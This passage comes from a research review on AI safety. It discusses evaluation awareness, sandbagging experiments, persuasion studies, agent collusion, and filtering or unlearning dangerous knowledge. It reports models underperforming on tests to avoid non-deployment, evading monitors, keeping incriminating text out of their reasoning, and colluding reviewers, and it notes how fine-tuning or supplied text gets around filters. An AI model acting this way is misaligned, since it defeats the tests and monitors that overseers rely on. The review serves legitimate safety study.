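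A capable model can also infer one part of this knowledge from another. If it knows that it is an AI, that companies test AI systems before release and that the email it is reading describes a suspiciously convenient crime, it has most of the information it needs to suspect a test. Separating the parts is therefore likely to work better for weaker models, which draw fewer such inferences. For stronger models, improving the tests may be more promising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests that models cannot distinguish from real settings, which would reduce the danger without limiting what models know.

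### Sandbagging

Evaluation awareness is already making models harder to test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

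Sandbagging would make the problem worse, since a model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous knowledge looks just like a safe one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews two experiments on sandbagging. In one, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers wherever right ones might provide dangerous information, and it did. In the other, the prompt gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and added that the model would not be deployed if it got more than half the questions right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

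Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think people read too much into such results. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming: a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models without good grounds.

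On sandbagging, they object that a model that fails when told to may just be following instructions. They make a similar objection about evaluation awareness. A model that can pick out transcripts of tests doesn't necessarily know when it is being tested, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. They want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

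The objection about instructions is a good one against citing these experiments as evidence that models tend to sandbag, but it is weaker against claims about capability. A model that fails convincingly when told to has shown that it can, and GPT-6 Astra provided the same kind of evidence when it underperformed undetected at OpenAI's instruction. Some later studies also include the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. For example, Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts through their whole procedure and found almost no spurious difference.

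A theoretical argument suggests that sandbagging could arise without instructions. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and Bishop (2025) studied a simple mathematical model of an agent that takes a series of tests and may be deactivated or retrained depending on its scores. They proved that an optimal rational agent would sandbag. They also built a statistical test that uses a sequence of scores to tell sandbagging from incompetence, and tried it in simulations. The proof applies to ideal agents that care about surviving, and it is not clear whether any language model resembles one.

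### The second research question

Jha and colleagues left open whether better situational awareness goes along with a greater capacity for sandbagging on safety tests.

Part of the answer follows from what sandbagging requires. A model that did badly everywhere would be useless, and its developers would notice. To hide an ability and still use it, the model has to underperform in tests and perform well elsewhere. Let h be the share of test questions it recognises as tests, f the share of real tasks it mistakes for tests, and D the number of points its score drops when it underperforms. Then

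score in real use − score in tests = (h − f) × D.

Suppose a model scores 80% when it tries and 40% when it underperforms, so D is 40 points, and it underperforms whenever it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of test questions (h) and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests (f), it scores 44% in tests and 76% in real use. If it can only guess which is which, it scores 60% in both, so the test does not understate its performance in real use. The best AUROC that Nayan and colleagues found, 0.71, would allow h − f to reach about 0.3 if the model's levels of suspicion on tests and on real tasks followed bell curves of equal width. The model would then score about 12 points lower in tests than in real use.

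If a model can fail on purpose, getting better at recognizing tests therefore makes it better able to sandbag selectively, which means underperforming on tests but not on real tasks. Knowing that it is an AI, or that it reads X-rays badly, doesn't change the gap between its test and real-task performance unless that knowledge also helps it spot tests or fake mistakes. The usual experiments can't show how much awareness contributes, because the prompt tells the model what to do and when. A better experiment would instruct a model to underperform only on tests, mix test questions with real tasks, and leave the model to work out which are which. Researchers could then teach copies of the model different facts about themselves and see which copies show a larger gap.

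The closest existing evidence compares different models. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On scales from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness and 0.18 for sandbagging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong awareness but seldom acted against monitoring, while Gemini 3 Pro did so much more often. Huang and colleagues conclude that greater awareness doesn't necessarily lead to stronger evasion, and suggest that alignment training may explain the difference.

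This is mildly reassuring about what those models tend to do, but Jha and colleagues asked what models are able to do, and a model that rarely sandbags may be quite capable of it. The two averages come from different tests, so the difference between them means little. Huang and colleagues also combine their measurements into a single risk score in which situational awareness always counts as a danger. A chatbot would therefore get a higher risk score if it became better at recognising its setting and so stopped giving children advice meant for nurses.

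## Understanding people, persuading them and cooperating

A chatbot that can tell a child from a nurse can give each suitable advice, but it can also work out which would be easier to fool. Grietzer and Jha raise this problem in one sentence of their essay on the word "alignment", where they say that researchers who try to give AI systems an understanding of rich social contexts may produce abilities with a "dual use" for deception and manipulation. They offer this as an example of how attention to current harms can lead people to overlook more technical risks, and they don't estimate how large the effect is.

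Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is fine, but it infers from her earlier messages that she is grieving. It could use that inference to suggest that she call her sister or to sell her a subscription. A misaligned system could use the same skill to find the engineer most likely to give it access to a server. Social understanding therefore seems to strongly support the conflict argument's second premise, that a socially useful competence would also help a misaligned system.

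### Keeping models ignorant of people

One response is to build AI systems that know as little as possible about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked safety researchers to put more effort into this approach. They used "human model" to mean anything a system learns about human values, preferences or thinking, such as a way of predicting which plans people will approve.

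Their main argument is that audits may be less reliable when an AI system can predict what its judges will approve. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and people check its designs on invented data before building anything. The check is useful only if designs that look good usually are good. A system that knows nothing about its judges can make a bad design look good only by accident, but one that can predict their approval may end up aiming for it.

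For example, suppose one design in ten is good and good designs pass the check 90% of the time. If bad designs pass 5% of the time, two-thirds of the designs that pass are good. If knowledge of the judges raises the pass rate for bad designs to 50%, only one in six of the designs that pass is good.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. They concede that a system's ignorance of people doesn't entirely remove the problem, because developers who keep adjusting the system until its designs pass are also selecting for designs that fool them. But they think this pressure is weaker than when the system itself optimises for approval.

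They also worry that a bug might leave a system maximising something without limit. That would be bad if the system were maximising solved puzzles, and much worse if a sign error made it minimise human welfare. Understanding people well also makes it easier to manipulate them, since it reveals which mistakes they make and which loopholes they overlook. And a system that accurately represents what humans value gives blackmailers something to threaten.

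Two further arguments are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. A system that predicts people who pursue goals might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

They acknowledge several difficulties with building AI that doesn't model people. Human preferences are the obvious source of information about what a system should do. Even a task description can contain information about people, since a transit network is built for them and a puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it. It is also unclear how a brilliant theorem prover with no idea of human values would lead to a good future. They conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should decide which early on.

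Rohin Shah, also at DeepMind, later debated the proposal with Garrabrant. He agreed that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, and he favoured steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he thought avoiding human models was unlikely to work, because a system can learn reasoning from people much more easily than it can discover it from scratch. People can also make a system safer by giving feedback on how it reaches its answers, although this teaches it more about them. A physics system far more intelligent than humans might also seek more resources, study the people in its way, and quickly learn everything it had missed about them.

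By then Garrabrant had a different main reason for the proposal. He thought overseers might one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or people, but he was much more pessimistic about telling whether a system thinking about people means to help or manipulate them. A rule against thinking about people would then be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulating them.

For general-purpose chatbots, it is too late to follow the original proposal. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, but developers of the leading models chose human text. It is hard for a model to predict what people will write without learning what they know, want and fall for. Fine-tuning on human ratings then teaches it what they approve of.

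The proposal still makes sense for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Part of Garrabrant's later version might also apply to general models. A developer could monitor a model's internal activity while it designs a chip, and stop the model if it starts reasoning about its overseers. This would require better tools for reading that activity than the probes researchers use to detect evaluation awareness.

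### What makes a chatbot persuasive

If a model's persuasiveness comes from understanding people, then having more information about a person should make it better at persuading them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested this, among other things, on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

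Information about the person increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising the arguments added more than 1 point. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques that depend more on social skill, moral reframing (fitting the argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experiences), were less persuasive than the plain instruction.

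This weakens the dual-use worry about social understanding, at least for opinions on policy. The ability to produce relevant facts quickly mattered most, and people also want that from a medical chatbot. But the models had only a participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some cases, a few details such as age and political party. A chatbot that has talked to someone every day for a year has far more information about them, and might make better use of it.

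Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. For open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

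The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. A large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run short of true ones when pushed to produce many facts. In another test, fine-tuning open models on successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were. A developer could therefore probably make a persuasive model more truthful without making it less persuasive. That would help with misinformation, but a misaligned model that persuades people with accurate claims is still dangerous.

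*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed a UK policy by text for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human. The table shows how far their opinions moved relative to those of people who chatted about a non-political topic.

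| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
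| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage in the policy discussions came largely from writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

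Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

These participants were paid to read long political arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group got a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another got an unmodified chatbot, and the third got an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

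Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The small covert effect may partly reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so it is better evidence of how often people encounter covert arguments than of how well they resist the ones they read.

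Persuasive effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations.

Reaching people is hard too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic firm that sent more than 3 million texts and got about 35,000 conversations with voters, about one for every 86 texts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if superhuman persuasion were as useful as the experiments suggest, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results. He finds no evidence that they are.

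The US midterm elections of November 2026 are weaker evidence against AI's persuasiveness than they may seem. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that sponsors spent more than $187 million promoting nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, most of them Republican, and that the Democrats won easily. But the experiments found that AI is so persuasive because it converses with people, which advertisements don't do. And nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

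For takeover prevention, the people to study are engineers and auditors rather than voters, because a misaligned system might need to persuade only a few of them. Their jobs require them to talk to it, so they can't ignore it as most voters ignore a text message. The effect might not have to last for months if an auditor approves a release the same afternoon. But an auditor who knows that a model may be trying to deceive her is probably harder to persuade than a volunteer with a mild opinion about UK policy. We can't determine how much harder from the experiments on voters and online volunteers.

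### Limiting the ability or governing its use

Several findings favour leaving models' ability to persuade intact and governing how people use it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for one side moved people's opinions, while the same models without those instructions had no detectable effect. The danger in that experiment came from the instructions, which a company or regulator can control.

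AI's ability to persuade also does good. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, even when the AI had no instruction to persuade and only supplied facts and counterarguments. Preventing it from using evidence sharply weakened the effect. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine and over immigration. In the first experiment, polarisation fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. A model that could no longer assemble a persuasive set of facts would be worse at reducing both conspiracy beliefs and polarisation.

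Disclosure by itself does little to protect people from AI persuasion. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an AI, attributed to a human expert or left unlabelled, although more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably protect them. Teaching people may work better than labelling, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some success with a brief lesson.

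Rules could also target deception. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is good but hard to apply to a chatbot that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes. Few people can inspect that many reasons, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants couldn't tell the true ones from the false. Developers are therefore mainly responsible for accuracy.

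Developers' choices also affect how persuasive a model is. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

The strongest evidence for limiting AI's ability to persuade comes from small open models. Adding the persuasion reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama's effect on people's views from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop, where a company can't enforce its usage rules. This training requires records of which conversations changed people's minds, so restricting those records is one way to limit the ability. The UK AI Security Institute already does this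 by not allowing researchers to share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. The public loses little from this restriction, but other researchers have less data for checking the results.

Capping the length and speed of messages removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, but participants' ratings of how much they had learned were also about 12 points lower. The cap limits the product without changing the model, so anyone with their own copy of the model could remove the cap.

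On the whole, the evidence supports governing the general ability to persuade, which is hard to separate from the ability to inform, and limiting training and data whose only purpose is persuasion. This helps more against people who misuse AI than against a misaligned system, which may ignore its instructions, so auditors would be wise to rely more on tests and logs than on the system's own reports.

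### Cooperation between AI systems

Understanding others also helps AI systems work together. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues for research on the abilities agents need to cooperate: understanding one another, communicating, making commitments that others can trust, and building institutions. As more AI systems act for different people, failures to cooperate could waste a great deal or lead to conflict. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that the same abilities can help some agents collude against others, or deceive and coerce them.

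Andrew Critch made a related case in 2020, when he ranked areas of AI research by how much they would help humanity avoid extinction. He argued that aligning one system with one user is not enough, and that people worried about AI risk concentrate on it too much. For example, ten companies could have AI systems that all obey their owners, yet the systems could compete so fiercely that no company could slow down without falling behind, even if every owner wanted to. Critch later wrote that most of the extinction risk he expects from advanced AI comes from processes of this kind, which continue regardless of which agents take part.

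Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that the value of cooperative ability depends on whether one system becomes far more powerful than all the others. If one does, the main question is who controls it. If there are instead many powerful systems, they need to be good at coordinating. Kosoy thought that sufficiently capable systems might be good at this automatically, but that nobody can count on it. Kosoy also warned that if individual systems are badly aligned, it might be better for them to be bad at coordinating.

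Suppose a company uses one AI agent to write code and another to review it. If both are aligned, better coordination means fewer misunderstandings and faster work. If both are misaligned but can't coordinate, the reviewer may still catch most of the flaws the writer plants, perhaps because its own aims are different. If they can coordinate, the reviewer may let every flaw through. If collusion is 50 times as bad as better teamwork is good, the company would want the agents to coordinate better only if it were at least 98% sure that they are aligned.

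This is another case of opposed effects, but the fourth premise, that no alternative gives the same benefit without the added competence, is open to challenge. The company might keep most of the benefit of teamwork if it used a reviewer from a different developer and had the agents communicate only through short messages that its staff can read. These precautions would work less well against agents that can predict each other well enough to collude without exchanging messages.

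## Removing knowledge from models

Restricting the messages agents can exchange leaves their abilities intact. A developer could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or remove it after training. Jha and colleagues think this could serve both social alignment and takeover prevention, since it would deny the knowledge to people planning attacks and to misaligned systems. The public benefits less as more harmless knowledge is lost too.

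### Filtering, unlearning and localisation

*Data filtering* takes place before a model learns anything. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, designed a filter for biology that might help someone build a weapon. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the subject and compiles a blocklist of telling words, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searches the training data for these words. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the pretraining documents.
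3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts labelled, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to be dangerous.
4. The program removes the documents above a chosen threshold, and the developers train a model from scratch on what is left.

For most of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones. Even with the classifier, filtering takes less than 1% as much computation as training.

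*Unlearning* starts with a model that already knows the unwanted subject. In a leading method called RMU, developers fine-tune the model so that text on that subject produces scrambled activations, while other text produces the usual ones. A little more fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, so much of it seems to survive in the weights.

*Localisation* lets the model learn the subject but confines the knowledge to a part that developers can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer for this purpose. When the model trained on text labelled as dangerous, only the reserved part changed. When it trained on text labelled as safe, the reserved part was switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. Unlabelled text changed the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

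This method works well even when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then removed its knowledge of Spanish. Afterwards, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 1 million tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million. The method probably works because once the reserved part of the model begins to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changes that part.

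In another experiment, they removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia and measured how much fine-tuning on biology would restore it.

| How the model lost its biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
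| Localisation | 92 million tokens |

Localisation was as hard to reverse as the stricter filter, and the model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but training on general knowledge was about 6% slower. A single training run also yields both a complete model, which could go to vetted medical researchers, and a reduced one for everyone else. The public would then lose less from the removal, though the complete model would still have the knowledge if it turned out to be misaligned. The largest model in these experiments had only 254 million parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

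### Knowledge of weapons

O'Brien and colleagues focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without filtering, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each about virology, bioterrorism and laboratory techniques. The questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for the knowledge someone would need to make a weapon.

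A model can get 46% on the test without knowing the subject by always choosing the longest answer, when random guessing would get 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

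The filtered models also withstood tampering much better than models with other safeguards. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, they still had less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text much as RMU does. It stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles.

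Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using what it reads later. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A misaligned system with a browser could look up some of what its developers had filtered out. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by giving trusted scientists a database that it withholds from other users.

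Anthropic tried filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that it lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They called this a 33% relative reduction, counting only the part of the score above random guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

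The unfiltered model knew little about weapons, so this is modest evidence. Filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. When the filter was too aggressive, it mainly hurt the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

It was also hard to predict which filter would work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counts as harmful, was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on real training data, the trained model's score on weapons questions went up slightly. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

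### A 7,000-fold slowdown

If a news story contains one paragraph of virology, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the story or leave the paragraph in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. A small classifier marked the tokens that belonged to the unwanted subject. In the most thorough version, they replaced each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never saw the original tokens or learned to predict them.

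Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to give useful information about weapons, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field. They tried to remove medical knowledge from the models while keeping knowledge of biology.

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, they report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine. This means that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after 1/7,000 of the training computation, not that training took longer. If the full training took 7,000 hours on some machine, an unfiltered model would reach the same level in medicine after one hour.

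Filtering whole documents gave about a 30-fold slowdown. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. The 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure how hard it is to restore the knowledge. Restoring it is far easier, although it took about 13 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after RMU.

The trend with size may not continue, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses, or work out the missing facts from general chemistry and physics. Developers could prevent it from working out the facts only by removing much of the chemistry and physics too, which would make the model far less useful. Rathi and Radford reply that a model without the facts would have to reason about them at length in its chain of thought, giving a monitor more chances to notice. This argument is weaker for models like GPT-6 Astra, which can keep incriminating text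 out of their reasoning.

### The cost of a badly drawn boundary

Rathi and Radford also asked their models health questions that people commonly search for, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Answers from the models with token filtering were three to four times less relevant and coherent, and 10 to 20 times less correct. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another was fluent but falsely listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

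These models were supposed to be bad at medicine, and they kept nearly all their ability in other subjects, so the result isn't evidence that a weapons filter would ruin medical advice. But it does show what advice patients would get if a developer made a weapons filter so broad that it also removed ordinary medicine. Those patients would suffer an incompetence harm because the developer had tried to prevent a competence harm.

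Hazardous documents are hard to separate from harmless ones because weapons research and medicine share much of their vocabulary. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien's filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Some of the harmless documents it removes probably discuss vaccines or outbreaks.

Filters can also remove some people's writing more than others'. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that a blocklist meant to clean up web text had removed text by and about minorities. A word list removes both insults and people's descriptions of their own lives if they contain the same listed words. That list targeted offensive language, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to a biology filter, but a list of disease names could remove much of what patients write about living with those diseases.

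### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A developer who filters out a subject still has to decide what the model should do when someone asks about it. Declining a question about bone cysts, for example, is better than making up an answer. But Rathi and Radford cite Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to align on toxic requests. Such models were worse at recognising toxic text.

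Rathi and Radford found the opposite with medicine. They fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer other requests. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, and hardly any more of the other requests. But a model trained on filtered documents refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

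Their explanation is that toxic text is harder to recognise than medical text. A model without medical training can recognise medical text because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly combines familiar words in hostile ways, so a model needs examples to recognise it. The researchers tested this with linear probes. In the filtered models, a probe could tell medical text from other text almost as well as in an unfiltered one, but it did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse medicine as a whole, but probably not to answer questions about strokes while refusing questions about epidemics. This might also explain why document filtering failed, since it leaves medical words in other documents, which makes them more familiar to the model.

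O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. A model can be abusive without any special knowledge, and it can pick up the tendency from all kinds of text. Precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. On this view, filtering works well for limiting capabilities but is unreliable for changing propensities.

The two explanations are compatible. The one based on propensities covers more cases, such as a model's willingness to attempt harmful requests, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as speculation. The probes give some direct support to the one based on familiar words.

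### Knowledge about AI

Developers could also filter what a model learns about AI, an approach the researcher Beren Millidge argued for in 2023. He reasoned that a misaligned model would need detailed situational awareness to deceive its overseers reliably. It would also need to know what behaviour they want and, if they inspect its internal activity, roughly how they do so. A model could learn almost all of this from the internet, but could hardly work it out from a small amount of unrelated text.

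Millidge therefore proposed leaving alignment research and machine learning papers out of the training data. He guessed that removing the main alignment forums and one large archive of papers would eliminate about 80% of this material. He expected little loss of general ability, since these texts are a tiny part of the data. If the filter worked, it would reduce evaluation awareness without any change to the tests.

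One objection is that a model that has never read alignment research will be less useful for doing it, and some plans for aligning advanced AI depend on AI help with that research. Millidge suggested training a model without the research, checking that it is safe, and only then fine-tuning a specialised copy on alignment papers under close supervision. Even this copy would not see the exact protocols developers use to test it.

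Teaching a model the filtered material later may be technically feasible. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, and they conclude that a developer could add the material afterward at a reasonable cost. But a safety check on the filtered model would not settle whether a copy taught that material is safe. The developers would have to test the copy again, and it would know more about tests than the original model did.

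The public would also lose out, because students could no longer get much help with machine learning and small companies would find it harder to build their own systems. Chen and colleagues suggest a narrower filter, aimed at papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive, scheme or sabotage, and at documents that encourage such behaviour. Removing these would affect fewer people outside AI safety.

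### Adding examples of good behaviour

Text about AI may also affect what models tend to do. The internet is full of stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to predict this text may come to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant, and then behave that way when it plays one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea, known as *self-fulfilling misalignment*, by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters:

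- one trained on ordinary web text;
- one trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the data in all;
- one trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems that misbehave;
- one trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high.

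The artificial documents made up about 1% of the training text. Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

The researchers drew 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and similar sources and based the artificial documents on those scenarios. They drew the rest from textbooks and wrote no documents about them, to see whether the effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

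| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Overall, the ordinary model chose the aligned action only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Filtering raised this rate, but adding good examples raised it far more. The improvement on the textbook scenarios suggests that the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. Combining filtering with good examples worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

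Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning for chat and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model with bad examples did better than the ordinary one. This fits the research on toxic text, in which some exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to train against.

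A developer wouldn't have to retrain a model from scratch to add good examples, because most of the benefit remained when the researchers added them only in the last tenth of training. The models with good examples also did only slightly worse on general ability, scoring 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests.

Good examples may work better than filtering because many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI in such situations. But the models were small and chose between two written options, and each version had only one training run. A model that picks the right answer about its successor might still act differently during a long task with real tools. The good examples also did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much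 more widely.

Tice and colleagues measured what a model tends to do, whereas Millidge wanted to limit what it could do, so these results don't refute him. The good examples might work against his aim, because a story about an AI that refuses to deceive its overseers also teaches the model about deception and oversight. A model trained on such stories would probably be less inclined to scheme but might be better at it if it did. The study didn't measure that ability. Tice and colleagues would add good examples and still consider filtering out details such as how developers monitor a model's chain of thought.

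### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot filtered the training data of a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks and kept the model's general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

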